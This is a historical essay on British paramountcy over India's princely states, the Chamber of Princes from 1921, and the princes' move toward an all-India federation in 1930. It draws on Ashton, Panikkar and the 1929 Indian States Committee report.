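# The Chamber of Princes and the failed all-India federation of 1935

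## Who were the Indian princes, and how much power did they have?

The Indian princes were the hereditary rulers of several hundred princely states, territories that Britain dominated but did not govern directly. The rest of the country, British India, consisted of provinces under British officials. In 1921 Britain gave the princes a consultative assembly, the Chamber of Princes. In 1930 leading rulers offered to join British India in a single federation, and the British Parliament provided for one in the Government of India Act of 1935. Each ruler could choose whether to join, and the federation never began because too few did.

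What the princes could offer or refuse in those years depended on their relationship with Britain, which had developed over more than a century and was not set out in any single document.

### The states in numbers

In December 1927 the British government appointed the three-man Indian States Committee to examine its relations with the princely states. The committee (1929) counted 562 states, which covered about two-fifths of India, excluding Burma, and held about a fifth of its people. It sorted the states by their rulers' standing in the Chamber of Princes.

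| Class | Number | Area (square miles) | Population | Revenue (crores of rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers with their own seat in the Chamber | 108 | 514,886 | 59,847,186 | 42.16 |
| Rulers who together elected twelve members | 127 | 76,846 | 8,004,114 | 2.89 |
| Estates and other holdings with no seat | 327 | 6,406 | 801,674 | 0.74 |

A crore is ten million, and a crore of rupees was then worth about £750,000. The first class had 87 per cent of the people and 92 per cent of the revenue. The average holding in the third class had fewer than 2,500 inhabitants.

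Even the larger states differed greatly in size. According to Ashton's *British Policy Towards the Indian States* (1977), only 28 had more than half a million people. Hyderabad, in the south, was about as large as England and Scotland combined and had over 14 million inhabitants (the committee, using the 1921 census, put the figure at 12.5 million). At the other extreme, Veja-no-ness, an estate in the western peninsula of Kathiawar, had 184 people on less than a third of a square mile.

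Much of this unevenness was an accident of timing. In the south, as Ashton explains, stronger Indian rulers had swallowed the small ones before the British arrived. In central and western India, territory was still changing hands when Britain defeated the Marathas, the leading power of the region, in 1817. Lord Hastings, the Governor-General, then recognised whoever held it, without a general inquiry into titles and before the stronger rulers could absorb the weaker ones. More than a century later, 286 of the 327 smallest holdings lay in Kathiawar and neighbouring Gujarat, where British-appointed officers did much of the governing.

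### What the rulers gave up and what they kept

The British called their supremacy over the states paramountcy, and they called the Crown, in its dealings with the states, the paramount power. Paramountcy began with agreements between individual rulers and the East India Company, the trading corporation that built British rule in India before the Crown took over in 1858. A ruler gave up the right to make war or peace, or even to communicate with a foreign government. In return, the Company promised to protect the state, and the ruler continued to govern it.

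Rulers also lost the right to deal freely with each other. They could not cede, sell or exchange territory, or settle a dispute with a neighbouring state, without British approval. The jurist Sir Henry Maine explained in 1863 that since Britain did not let the states fight one another, it had to deal with the quarrels that would otherwise have led to war. The rule kept the peace, but because Britain acted for the rulers in all their relations with one another until the early twentieth century, they had little practice in bargaining as a group. Some officials preferred to keep them apart. The India Forum's *India’s Princes, the Ingenious Rebels against the Crown* (2022) quotes one who warned that the states "taken singly, cannot give us serious trouble", but that a princes' "trade union" would be a formidable power.

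Because Britain protected the princes, it also claimed a right to intervene in their states. The British reasoned that a ruler backed by their troops no longer had to fear his subjects, so they shared the blame if he governed badly. In the decades before 1857 the Company acted on this by annexing states on grounds of misrule, including Oudh in the north. It took others when a ruler died without a direct heir. Most princes stayed loyal during the great revolt of 1857, and the Crown then gave up annexation. In 1862 Lord Canning, the first Viceroy, issued written grants (sanads) that recognised the rulers' right to adopt heirs, but he reserved the power to step in against serious abuses. From then on Britain removed the offending ruler instead of annexing his state, as it did with the Gaekwar (ruler) of Baroda in 1875.

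### How a rule for one state became a rule for all

Only forty states had treaties, according to the Indian States Committee. A larger number had some other engagement or a sanad, and Britain had recognised the rest in various ways. Many of the documents were old and did not provide for railways or telegraphs. British officials filled the gaps with what they called usage, meaning established practice in which the rulers had acquiesced.

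Ashton describes how usage spread. When a new question came up, the Government of India would settle it in writing with one state whose attitude made a written agreement necessary, then treat the principle as binding on the others. Sometimes it simply announced a principle. In 1891 it laid down that once a state's own railway formed part of a line running beyond the state's borders, the ruler must hand over jurisdiction along the track, though later decisions softened this. The government could also extend British Indian statutes to the states. Saksena's *Jousting Over Jurisdiction* gives the example of an 1879 act that required a licence to capture wild elephants. A year later the government issued rules applying it to an area that included the state of Keonjhar.

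Clear treaty language did little to protect the princes from interference. In 1800 the Company declared in its treaty with the Nizam, the ruler of Hyderabad, that it had "no manner of concern" with his children, relations, subjects or servants. By 1804 it had pressed the state into accepting its choice of chief minister, and in 1820 it put British officers over the district administration.

In 1919 Sir Robert Holland, the acting head of the department that dealt with the states, conceded that Britain had not always sought the rulers' consent to new doctrine. He said customary practice had grown through a process that was benevolent in intention but "to some extent arbitrary".

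### Why the rulers wanted a definition and Britain refused one

The princes who hired the barrister Sir Leslie Scott to argue for them before the Indian States Committee wanted a fixed limit on British power over their states. Scott and his colleagues based that limit on contract law. They argued that each state had once been fully sovereign and still held every power it had not ceded. The Crown had to prove that a particular state had consented to give up a power, and could not rely on another state's consent. In their view, paramountcy was only a name for the powers all the states had ceded, which concerned foreign affairs and security. If it were a source of new powers, they argued, only British discretion would limit British interference.

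The committee accepted that the treaties still bound the Crown and that each state's case deserved separate treatment, but it rejected most of the princes' other arguments. Nearly all the states had been subordinate to the Mughal empire, the Marathas or the Sikhs before the British came, and the British had created some of them. The princes' long list of grievances showed that Britain had acted well beyond foreign affairs and security for generations. No formula could cover in advance what a changing country would require. The committee concluded that "paramountcy must remain paramount", and added that only paramountcy had kept the states from annexation.

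The committee had the better case on the history, but its use of the grievances is weaker. A long record of interference shows where the limit lay only if the rulers' acquiescence counts as consent, and they had little means of refusing. No court could enforce their treaties against the Crown. Britain claimed the right to decide all disputes between states, as well as its own disputes with them. A 1920 resolution had provided for independent commissions to advise on such cases, but the government had not appointed one by 1929.

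Even the greatest of the princes could not avoid this. In 1925 the Nizam, who was disputing Britain's hold on the territory of Berar, wrote that he and the British government were equals in internal affairs. The Viceroy, Lord Reading, replied in March 1926 that British supremacy existed independently of treaties and that no ruler could claim to negotiate as an equal. Yet Pillai (2025), in *From international to imperial*, argues that nineteenth-century British officials took pains to establish that the states were sovereign, because the legitimacy of British conquests rested partly on it, and then hollowed out that sovereignty in one dispute after another.

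### The men and offices above the princes

Ultimate authority lay in London with the Secretary of State for India, a minister who headed the India Office and answered to Parliament. In India, authority lay with the Viceroy, who represented the Crown and, as Governor-General, headed the Government of India. Under the Viceroy, the Political Department supervised the states through resident officers, though many of the lesser states dealt with a provincial government instead. Ashton puts the pool of officers for supervising the states and for foreign affairs at about 180, some 70 per cent of them from the Indian Army and the rest from the civil service.

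The arrangement left the states poorly placed in any conflict with British India. The Viceroy ran the Political Department personally, and its secretary had no vote in the Governor-General's council, where other members represented finance, railways and commerce. Customs duties and railway policy directly affected the states, and the princes complained that nobody on the council argued their case. The Indian States Committee agreed that they were at a disadvantage, but advised against giving them a member of the council, partly because the princes valued their direct access to the Viceroy.

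Britain also ranked the rulers by the number of guns its forces fired to greet them. Royal Ark's *Salute States* lists the salutes as they stood in August 1947. Hyderabad, Mysore, Jammu and Kashmir, Baroda and Gwalior were at the top, with 21 guns. The scale went down by twos to nine, and most rulers had no salute. Bhopal had 19 guns, and Bikaner and Patiala had 17 each; the rulers of all three would be prominent in the argument over federation. Size, military strength and lineage all counted towards the number. Britain could add guns for one ruler's lifetime, or for use only inside the state, so the salute was a reward it could grant easily and that rulers coveted. The number of guns generally matched the order of precedence, but McLeod (1994), in *The English Honours System in Princely India, 1925–1947*, points out that one prince could outrank another who had more guns.

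### Sovereign in name

The princes had little real control over external affairs but held real power over much of what happened at home, so the term "nominal sovereigns", which historians often use for them, is only partly accurate. In one of the larger states, power was divided roughly as follows.

| Matter | What a ruler could decide alone | What Britain controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Law and justice | Making and withdrawing laws; appointing and dismissing judges; final appeals | Cases involving British troops in cantonments, European British subjects and some Crown servants |
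| Government and money | Choosing ministers; taxing and spending | Remedies for gross misrule, up to deposition |
| Succession | Little: a natural heir in the direct line succeeded as a matter of course | Consent to adoptions; the choice between rival claimants; government while a ruler was a child |
| Other states | Everyday contact, increasingly after 1900 | Transfers of territory and the settlement of disputes |
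| Foreign countries | Nothing | War, peace and all communication |
| Defence | Keeping a state force | The final word on arms, military establishments and strategic railways and roads |

Rulers kept British officials out of their states' business where they could. According to The India Forum, rulers of Jaipur hid millions of rupees of revenue for decades to reduce the tribute they owed. In 1922 the British Resident at Hyderabad complained that he had not had five minutes' confidential talk with the Nizam. These tactics did not give rulers any say over what the officials could lawfully do.

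By the 1920s, the British were also choosing to interfere less, because they had come to see the princes as allies against Indian nationalism and did not want to offend them. The Indian States Committee counted only eighteen active interventions in the states' administration in ten years, and only three in which a ruler lost his powers. The committee considered this a good record, though some princes had told it that Britain should have acted sooner in some of these cases. Ashton judges the policy harshly, arguing that standards of government in the states fell rapidly while it lasted.

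### Rulers and their subjects

The people who bore the cost had few ways to object. Mysore, Travancore and Baroda had legislative councils with limited functions, and Mysore and Travancore also had representative assemblies. Elsewhere, Ashton writes, autocracy was the usual system, though powerful nobles checked the ruler in some states. Only 30 of the 108 rulers in the top class had set up a legislative council, and most of those councils could only advise. Only 56 had a privy purse, a fixed sum for the ruler's own use; the other 52 had no such division between their own spending and the state's. The Indian States Committee declined to hear associations claiming to represent the states' subjects, because their grievances lay outside its instructions, and accepted only written statements from them.

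So when "the states" asked for something in these years, the request came from their rulers, and a safeguard for a ruler's treaty rights could also protect him against his own subjects. The committee held that Britain's promise to maintain the princes' privileges applied even in the face of a widespread popular demand for change, and that Britain would then have to suggest reforms that met the demand "without eliminating the Prince".

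The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party in British India, posed a different threat to the princes. Pillai describes how nationalists between the wars denied that the states had any international standing. They feared that recognising hundreds of sovereigns would break up India, and they wanted a united democratic republic in which only the people were sovereign. The more power Britain conceded to Indian politicians, the more likely it became that paramountcy, still undefined, would one day pass to a nationalist government. The princes told the committee that Britain must not transfer its rights and obligations to such a government without their agreement, and the committee fully supported them on this point.

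## What was the Chamber of Princes, and what did it achieve?

The Chamber of Princes was an assembly of 120 members in which Indian rulers discussed their common concerns with the Viceroy. It first met on 8 February 1921. Britain had long kept the rulers from acting together, so letting them meet regularly was a considerable change of policy. But the Chamber could only advise, several of the largest states refused to take part, and by 1929 its leaders had not obtained the fixed limit on British interference that they most wanted.

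### Fifteen years of hesitation

Lord Minto suggested a Council of Princes in May 1906, within months of becoming Viceroy. His predecessor, Lord Curzon, had partitioned Bengal in 1905, which helped provoke a militant nationalist movement. Minto wanted loyal allies and thought a council of rulers could be a "possible counterpoise to Congress aims". Curzon had suggested a council too, but according to Ashton he meant it only to deal with the states' contributions to a scheme for imperial troops.

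Minto's officials opposed the council. Sir Denzil Ibbetson, who governed the Punjab, warned that princes who were free to confer might unite against the government. John Morley, the Secretary of State, was also worried. In a letter of June 1906, he asked what the council would discuss, what influence it would have over the executive, and whether the princes would try to find out the government's secrets.

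Minto next considered an Imperial Advisory Council that would seat princes beside landlords from British India. The rulers of Hyderabad, Mysore and Baroda refused to sit with people they considered inferior, including other princes. When Minto returned to the idea of a small council of princes in 1908, Morley raised the problems of expense, precedence and housing. Morley was willing to allow a trial if the government could devise a workable scheme, but Minto let the matter drop.

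Ganga Singh, the Maharaja of Bikaner, did the most to revive the idea. (Contemporaries usually called a ruler by the name of his state.) Bikaner had reason to distrust the Political Department. The British had restricted his powers until 1907, and Sir Charles Bayley, his first political agent (the British officer assigned to his state), used to demand reports on petitions from Bikaner's subjects. In a note in January 1914, Bikaner proposed that the princes should assemble before the Viceroy's legislature decided anything "even remotely affecting the states". Lord Hardinge, then Viceroy, thought the note contained "a good deal of rubbish". John Wood, the Political Secretary, could not imagine princes taking part in the regular machinery of government.

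By May 1916 Wood had changed his mind. The princes had supported Britain in the war with Germany, and he did not want to lose their goodwill by ignoring their demand for collective discussion. He also argued that meetings would act as a "safety valve" and discourage the princes from communicating without the political officers' knowledge. Fear that the princes would combine had been an argument against a council ten years earlier, but Wood now used much the same fear to argue for one, because officials could at least watch what happened there.

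Lord Chelmsford, who had become Viceroy in April, would not set up a permanent body until Britain had decided the future direction of its rule in India. As a smaller step, he opened a Conference of Ruling Princes and Chiefs at Delhi on 30 October 1916. Forty rulers or representatives came, but Hyderabad, Mysore and Udaipur stayed away.

The 1916 conference mainly discussed how Britain should run a state while its ruler was a child. A small committee, which included Bikaner and the Maharaja of Gwalior, had proposed that a ruler who came of age could cancel anything the British had introduced during his minority. The conference endorsed this unanimously. Bayley, by then a member of the council that advised the Secretary of State in London, objected that the government had always avoided limiting its own freedom to act. Austen Chamberlain, the Secretary of State, made the Government of India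 remove the provision. He also told it to send him the agenda of any future conference, so that London could remove controversial subjects. The Indian States Committee later wrote that a resolution of 1917 had met the princes' complaint about minorities, but on Ashton's account it no longer contained the most important thing the princes had agreed on.

### What four princes asked for in 1918

In August 1917 Edwin Montagu, Chamberlain's successor, announced that Britain aimed to gradually establish responsible government in India, meaning government by ministers who answered to elected legislatures. The princes met again in November. Bikaner told them that no plan for India's progress was complete without the states, and called for a "constitutional Chamber" to safeguard their rights. Chelmsford invited the princes to draft a scheme.

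Four of them did so: the rulers of Bikaner, Alwar, Patiala and Nawanagar, all medium-sized states in the north and west. They presented the scheme to Montagu and Chelmsford at Delhi in February 1918, with six other rulers, none from the south. The princes complained that Britain tended to disregard their treaty rights, but could not cite a specific case offhand.

The Government of India's *Report on Indian Constitutional Reforms* (1918), usually known as the Montagu-Chelmsford Report, adopted much of the scheme but weakened several parts of it. The government was slow to carry out other parts.

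| What the four princes asked for | What Montagu and Chelmsford recommended | What the princes had by early 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| A Chamber of Ruling Princes to protect their rights | A permanent consultative council | A Chamber that could advise on general questions only |
| An advisory board of four princes, to advise the Political Department on everything concerning the states | A standing committee of the council | An elected Standing Committee of seven |
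| Judicial tribunals to determine disputes between states, or between a state and the government | Commissions that would report to the Viceroy, if he thought an inquiry desirable | A procedure, accepted in October 1920, that nobody had used |
| A commission of enquiry before a ruler lost his powers | Commissions of enquiry | A rule that the government must offer a commission before it acted |
| A joint committee on common interests, half from the Chamber and half from British India's legislature | Joint deliberation between the princes' council and the upper house of British India's legislature | Nothing |

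The princes' greatest loss was over tribunals. The four princes wanted a court that could settle disputes with the government. Under the 1918 recommendation, a commission made up of a senior judge and one nominee from each side would instead report to the Viceroy. If the Viceroy did not accept its finding, the Secretary of State would decide. The government therefore kept the final decision in disputes to which it was a party, and the Viceroy could avoid the procedure by not appointing a commission. The princes did better over deposition, because a ruler accused of misrule could now expect an inquiry before he lost his throne, though Britain still made the decision.

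The two sides also had different purposes. The Spectator (1918), summarising the report that July, described the new council as a means of drawing the states closer to British India. Bikaner and his colleagues also expected closer ties, and wrote that a "confederation" of provinces and states would probably be the only satisfactory answer in the end. But they wanted their rights protected first, while they were still dealing with British officials rather than elected ministers.

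### How the Chamber worked

The Chamber of Princes was founded in 1921, since it did not exist until it opened that February, but some accounts give 1919 or 1920. The documents in George V's *Formation of the Chamber of Princes* (1919) explain the confusion. The King announced in a proclamation of 23 December 1919 that he had assented to a Chamber, and the Viceroy and a number of princes spent the following year writing its constitution and rules. The King had intended to send the Prince of Wales to open it, but the Duke of Connaught, the King's uncle, opened it instead.

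Membership depended mainly on gun salutes. Rulers with eleven guns or more had seats of their own. So did rulers with nine guns, if they had full or nearly full powers at home or the government thought them fit for such powers. In all, 108 rulers qualified. The more powerful princes would have preferred classification by treaty rights. Panikkar (1932) reports in *Indian States and the Government of India* that Chelmsford answered that the salute list was imperfect but no other method was available.

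Another 127 states shared twelve elected members: four from the Bombay region, three from Bihar and Orissa, two each from the Punjab and the Central Provinces, and one from Central India. These were more than half of the represented states, but they had a tenth of the seats. By population they were only slightly under-represented. On the Indian States Committee's figures, each elected member represented about 667,000 people, against an average of 554,000 for a ruler with his own seat. The people of the 127 states had no part in choosing the elected members.

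The Viceroy presided over the sessions, which took place roughly once a year. The members elected one of the princes as Chancellor to lead their business, and the Maharaja of Bikaner was the first. Every member had one vote whatever the size of his state, as Open's *The forgotten third chamber of Parliament* points out. The Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled about a fifth of all the people in the states with their own seats, would have had the same single vote as the ruler of a state with a nine-gun salute.

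The King set the limits of debate in his message of February 1921. The Viceroy would consult the Chamber on matters that concerned the states in general, or jointly with British India or the rest of the Empire. The Chamber was to have "no concern" with any one state's internal affairs or relations with the government. Rulers did not have to attend or vote, and the Viceroy could let those who were absent put their views on record afterwards. The Indian States Committee noted in 1929 that the Chamber's decisions did not bind the princes, either as a body or individually.

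These restrictions suited both sides up to a point. A ruler did not want his neighbours discussing how he governed, and Panikkar thought it an advantage that no state gave up its independence by joining. But most disputes with Britain began in one state, over a railway, a succession or a tax, and the princes could not take up such a case in the Chamber until it became a general question. By then the British might already have settled the principle with the ruler concerned.

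The Standing Committee did the Chamber's work between sessions. It began with five members: the Chancellor and one prince each from Bombay, Central India, Rajputana and the Punjab. At its first session, the Chamber raised the number to seven and dropped the regional seats so that it would elect future members on merit. The committee could raise general questions with the government, and *Open* lists posts and telegraphs, aviation, dams and the extradition of criminals among the subjects it discussed. In practice, therefore, a prince on the committee had far more influence than one who only attended the annual session.

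### Who stayed away, and who took over

The Nizam of Hyderabad objected to the whole idea. He did not want the government to decide any question affecting his state on the advice of other princes. He argued that each ruler was a sovereign "entitled to conduct his business direct with the British Government", without other states or the legislatures of British India coming between them. The rulers of Baroda, Indore, Mysore, Jaipur and Udaipur took a similar view.

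The King's message partly addressed the Nizam's concerns by keeping the Chamber out of any single state's dealings with the government. But the Chamber advised on general policy, which would apply to Hyderabad whether or not he attended. By staying away he kept his claim to a separate relationship with the Crown but lost the chance to influence what the other princes recommended. Some of the rulers who abstained took part in the princes' politics in other ways. Jaipur had attended the Delhi meeting of February 1918, and the chief minister of Mysore helped the Standing Committee in its talks with the Viceroy in 1927.

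Gwalior took part in the Chamber, although the encyclopaedia article *Princely state* lists it with Baroda and Indore among the states that declined to join. Ashton, working from the government's files and the Chamber's printed proceedings, names its Maharaja as a member of the Standing Committee in November 1921. The Maharaja spoke against a resolution at that month's session. He resigned from the committee in 1924 but was still putting proposals to the Chamber that November. Ashton attributes his resignation partly to snobbery, because he was a Maratha of humble descent and most of the other committee members were Rajputs, from old warrior clans, who treated him as an outcast.

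With the largest states absent, the medium-sized ones took control, and they meant to keep it. When someone proposed at the first session that more of the small states should qualify for seats, Bikaner spoke of the danger of "being flooded and out-voted by the lesser Rulers". Alwar warned that princes who had decided to attend might stop coming if their views did not carry enough weight. The Standing Committee of November 1921 consisted of Bikaner, Gwalior, Cutch, Patiala, Nawanagar, Alwar and Palanpur, so all four authors of the 1918 scheme were on it. (Bikaner and Patiala were still allies; their later quarrel would help to split the princes over federation.)

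Ashton writes that every later change in the Standing Committee's membership preserved the dominance of medium-sized states from Rajputana, western India and the Punjab. This may be a little too strong. The five members who met the Indian States Committee in London in 1928 included the rulers of Kashmir, one of the five states with a 21-gun salute, and Bhopal, in Central India. The other three were the rulers of Patiala, Cutch and Nawanagar, so the old group still had a majority.

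An inquiry in Rajputana in 1920 suggests that these princes did not always speak for the others. Alwar and Bikaner were campaigning to abolish the post of Agent to the Governor-General, the senior British officer in the region, and to move the political agents out of the states. Sir Robert Holland, who held the post, asked all the Rajputana rulers what they thought. Only three wanted to abolish it, and most of the others wanted to keep it and saw good reasons for keeping the local agents too. Holland was defending his own job and told the rulers his opinion when he asked for theirs, so the result probably exaggerates their contentment. Even so, it is hard to believe that Alwar and Bikaner had the region behind them. Holland complained that the government listened too much to princes who spoke good English and had experience of public life, and was giving the impression that only those who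 agitated would get attention.

### The dispute over codification

The leading princes cared most about codification, the writing down of the rules that British officials applied to the states. Montagu and Chelmsford had proposed it in 1918, with the consent of the rulers concerned, to "simplify, standardize and codify" existing practice. Chelmsford told the princes that rigid standardisation was risky because states had different treaties, but that a cautious code had clear advantages.

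The larger states opposed a code. The Gaekwar of Baroda said it would have a "levelling and corroding influence" on the superior treaty rights of individual states. His fear was reasonable, because a ruler with a strong treaty could lose by a common rule, while one who had only a grant, or no document, could gain. Montagu, who had little patience with the aloofness of the big states, insisted on going ahead.

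In September 1919, before the Chamber existed, the rulers of Bikaner, Alwar, Nawanagar, Patiala and Cutch met as a committee with two officials, Holland and Sir George Lowndes, the legal member of the Viceroy's government. They considered a list of twenty-three practices that the princes said had encroached on their rights.

They disagreed at once about where to begin. Alwar wanted the two sides to define their positions first, establishing what Britain's rights were and where they ended, and then judge each practice against that definition. Lowndes proposed to start from the practices and see whether any conflicted with a treaty. The order mattered because Alwar's method would require Britain to show that a practice rested on an established right, while Lowndes's would let a practice stand unless a prince could point to a treaty that it broke, and most states had no treaty. The Maharao of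 Cutch found a compromise in which the committee would go through the twenty-three points and Alwar could return to his method later if it seemed necessary.

By November 1919 the committee had settled four points: princes' travel abroad, the taking of evidence in the states for criminal cases in British India, telephone lines, and princes' purchase of houses in British India. These were useful matters to settle, but none addressed when Britain could overrule or remove a prince. The Government of India was pleased with the "marked growth of mutual confidence". The five princes were less pleased and attached their own note to the report. They held that the treaties were the only correct standard for judging the states' rights and Britain's obligations, and that neither the passage of time nor any practice in which the princes had no say could alter the relations the treaties had established.

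The argument had moved little by January 1924, when the Standing Committee met J. P. Thompson, the new Political Secretary. Patiala asked why the government, which was giving up power to the people of British India, should not increase the powers of princes who had always been loyal. Thompson replied that many of the treaties were over a century old, and that a close study of them might justify a stricter interpretation of British rights. That August he offered to help Alwar draw up principles from the treaties, on condition that they took account of usage and bound nobody. Such a statement would have been of little use to the princes, who wanted something a future Viceroy could not ignore.

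By early 1929, after almost ten years, the two sides had agreed on nine points from a list that had grown beyond twenty-three. The Indian States Committee blamed procedure for the slow pace. Each time the Standing Committee and the Political Department reached a conclusion, the department asked provincial governments and political officers for their opinions, and they reopened the question. The committee advised sending agreed conclusions straight to the Viceroy. This would have helped with telephone lines, but it is much less likely to have helped with Alwar's question, which the government did not want to answer.

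Two British statements made this plain. In a letter to the Nizam in March 1926, published soon afterwards, Lord Reading wrote that even a court of arbitration could only advise the government. Three years later the Indian States Committee refused to define paramountcy. According to Ashton, it had little choice, because Lord Birkenhead, the Secretary of State, had arranged for its chairman to be told in advance that there could be no retreat from Reading's letter.

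### What the princes gained elsewhere

The Chamber's clearest success was a press law. An act of 1910 had let the government suppress newspapers that stirred up hatred against it or the princes. In 1921 an official committee recommended its repeal. Without the act, a prince would have had to sue any paper that attacked him, and the princes thought it beneath them to appear in court. At the Chamber's second session, in November 1921, the ruler of Alwar moved a resolution for a new protective law. Only the ruler of Gwalior spoke against it, arguing that asking for special protection would advertise the princes' weakness.

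The government was divided, but Sir William Vincent, its home member, came to support the princes. He feared that unprotected princes might encourage sedition against the British in their own states, as he said some had done before. In September 1922 he asked the Legislative Assembly of British India for leave to introduce a bill to protect them, and the Assembly refused. The next day Reading made the bill law without the Assembly's consent, using an emergency power that no Viceroy had used since the constitution of 1919 created it. This overrode the elected politicians with whom the princes would one day have to share a government.

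The princes also obtained a change in who supervised them. In 1918 many states dealt with a provincial government, and the reforms of 1919 gave Indian ministers some power in the provinces. The princes did not want these ministers to have authority over them. Preparations to transfer thirteen Punjab states to the central government began in November 1920, and the states of Kathiawar, Cutch and Palanpur followed in October 1924. Sir Malcolm Hailey, then the finance member, admitted that if he were the subject of a state he would rather be under the local government, where he would expect a fairer hearing. He still supported the transfer because he thought it wrong to put the princes under reformed provincial governments against their wishes. The Chamber deserves little credit for the change, since Montagu and Chelmsford had recommended it in 1918 and the first transfers were in preparation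 before the Chamber opened.

The Chamber had less success with money. In January 1926 the Maharaja of Bharatpur argued that people in the states paid customs duties and the salt tax through the prices of goods, yet all the revenue went to British India. The Chamber backed him unanimously, and Reading appointed a committee of five officials to examine the claim. Thompson thought the princes were right about customs. The other four disagreed, saying that the states could not have a say in tax policy while they insisted on their treaty rights and kept apart from British India. The committee left the question to the wider constitutional review that Britain had promised for British India, and the states received nothing for the time being.

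The government even used the Chamber as a reason not to negotiate. In May 1922 Bikaner asked Reading for a round-table conference with selected princes. Thompson objected that everyone at a round table met "on a footing of equality", which was impossible between the princes and the Viceroy. The government told Bikaner that the princes now had a Chamber and should use it. In 1924 he asked for informal talks followed by a committee of inquiry, so that Britain would settle the future of the states before it reviewed British India's constitution. Reading refused again, on the grounds that private talks would create a "camarilla", or clique, within the Chamber. Ashton remarks that a clique already controlled it. Lord Irwin, who succeeded Reading in April 1926, was more willing to talk. He met six rulers at Simla in May 1927, and their request for an inquiry led to the appointment of the Indian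 States Committee.

Panikkar gives a more favourable account of these years. He argues that the Chamber made the Political Department less arbitrary and let the princes resist new claims before they became established practice. His best example is aviation and wireless. When the government tried to claim sovereignty over the air above the states, the Standing Committee brought the matter up for discussion, whereas earlier the government would have treated it as its own affair. He adds that princes had gained a place in Indian delegations to imperial conferences, but Bikaner had attended the Imperial War Cabinet in 1917, before the Chamber existed, so this was not the Chamber's achievement. Panikkar was also not neutral, since he helped run the office that prepared the Standing Committee's case in 1928. Still, his point about consultation seems fair. The Indian States Committee also said that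 officials now usually discussed matters with the princes before deciding them, which they had not done in the past.

### No staff and no public

The Standing Committee had no permanent office or secretariat for its first seven years. This became embarrassing in January 1928, when the Indian States Committee arrived in Delhi to hear the princes' grievances and found that they had no case ready, though they had been asking for such an inquiry since 1924. Many states had not properly arranged their archives, and the princes said they could not formulate their claims without a long search. The Indian States Committee agreed to tour the states over the winter and hear the case in England later in the year.

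The Standing Committee then set up a Special Organisation to do the work. Its directors were Kailas Haksar, a minister of Gwalior; L. F. Rushbrook Williams, who served Patiala; and Panikkar. The organisation briefed the princes' lawyers and drew up *The British Crown & the Indian States*, the Chamber of Princes' history of the princes' relations with Britain. About three-quarters of the states in the Chamber supported the organisation. Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda, Travancore and several smaller states submitted separate cases, so the inquiry that the Standing Committee had worked for clearly showed Britain the princes' divisions.

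The Chamber was also no use for winning over the public, because it still met in private in early 1929. It could not make its members act either. Irwin had advised the princes to fix their personal allowances, give their officials security of tenure and set up independent courts. The Chamber accepted this advice in principle, but each ruler remained free to ignore it.

The Indian States Committee wanted the Political Secretary to meet the Standing Committee at least three times a year, on fixed dates. It wrote that the Chamber had to remain purely consultative for the present because the states had not reached "any real measure of agreement among themselves".

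## Why did leading princes offer to join a federation in 1930?

On 17 November 1930 the Maharaja of Bikaner told a conference in London that the princes were willing to join British India in a federation if the terms were satisfactory. Each state and province would keep its own government, and a central authority would deal with matters that concerned them all. Only four months earlier, leading princes had told the Viceroy that they would accept a consultative council instead.

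The leaders of the Chamber wanted Britain to stop interfering in their states, but they also wanted protection from the nationalists who might replace the British. These aims were hard to combine, but federation seemed to offer both. Hyderabad and Mysore, which had kept apart from the Chamber, supported federation for other reasons.

### Between Britain and the Congress

In August 1928 the Congress leader Motilal Nehru and the lawyer Tej Bahadur Sapru presented a draft constitution for a self-governing India. The new government would have inherited the existing Government of India's rights over the states, so paramountcy would have passed to elected politicians. In December Congress gave Britain a year to grant Dominion Status, meaning self-government within the Empire like Canada's, and threatened civil disobedience if it refused.

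In March 1929 the Indian States Committee opposed transferring, without the princes' agreement, their relationship with the Crown to an Indian government responsible to a legislature. But it refused to limit Britain's paramountcy over the states. In September the Nawab of Bhopal, the newest member of the Standing Committee, wrote to Lord Irwin, the Viceroy, offering an alliance. He argued that if Britain freed the princes from intervention, they would be more useful to it than any politician in British India.

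On 31 October 1929 Irwin announced that Dominion Status was the natural outcome of existing policy, and Britain invited representatives of British India and the states to a conference in London. Gandhi and Motilal Nehru would attend only if its task was to draft a Dominion constitution. Irwin could not promise that, so Congress stayed away and began its campaign for complete independence. Britain now badly needed the conference to succeed without Congress, and Ashton writes that the princes of the Standing Committee thought this gave them an exceptionally strong bargaining position.

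In February 1930, at the Chamber's first session with public proceedings, the Maharaja of Patiala, then Chancellor, declared that the Indian States Committee's findings had no authority unless the Chamber agreed to them. Irwin thought this attack was a tactical error, because many people in British India regarded paramountcy as the only protection the princes' subjects had.

Sir Robert Holland, who had moved from Rajputana to the Secretary of State's council in London, understood the princes better. He wrote in March that they assumed Britain would never transfer them to an Indian government, and could therefore demand limits on paramountcy in return for co-operating in a federal scheme. He advised telling them that a transfer was also still an open question. Wedgwood Benn, the Labour Secretary of State, agreed and passed the advice to Irwin, who did not act on it when he met the princes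 in July.

### What the government expected

The Statutory Commission, a group of British parliamentarians under Sir John Simon, had spent more than two years reviewing India's constitution. It reported in May 1930 that federation would come slowly. For the time being it proposed only a Council of Greater India, in which the states and British India could discuss common concerns.

Members of the Standing Committee met Irwin at Simla on 14 and 15 July, with representatives of Hyderabad, Mysore and Baroda. They told him that a federation "may possibly prove the most satisfactory solution", but that they would readily accept the council, subject to safeguards. Irwin promised to discuss paramountcy after the London conference, which he believed would keep it off the conference agenda. He also virtually assured them that future Viceroys would handle the states' affairs apart from their councils.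 Officials at the India Office were unhappy that he had conceded so much, and one minute concluded that "the princes have on the whole scored".

In September the Government of India sent London its own proposals for reform, which treated an all-India federation as "the ultimate ideal". Irwin wrote on 1 October that the princes might profess support for federation but would want to start with consultation "before they burn any boats". By then three plans to federate much sooner were already circulating.

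### Four ideas of federation

Lieutenant-Colonel Terence Keyes, who became British Resident at Hyderabad in February 1930, was the first to press for immediate federation. He feared that the provinces, once they governed themselves, would combine into a powerful federation without the princely states. Hyderabad had no coast, so its trade would depend on the provinces' goodwill. He also feared that regional movements in Maharashtra, Andhra and Berar might attack the Muslim elite that governed Hyderabad. In June he therefore advised the Nizam to accept British paramountcy and enter an all-India federation at once.

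The Nizam had already been studying a treaty of 1802 that promised him a free port on the Madras coast, and he found the argument for federation persuasive. Keyes thought he had also accepted paramountcy, but Ashton shows that he had only half accepted it. The Nizam wanted Britain to stay strong enough to protect him, as long as it did not use its power inside Hyderabad.

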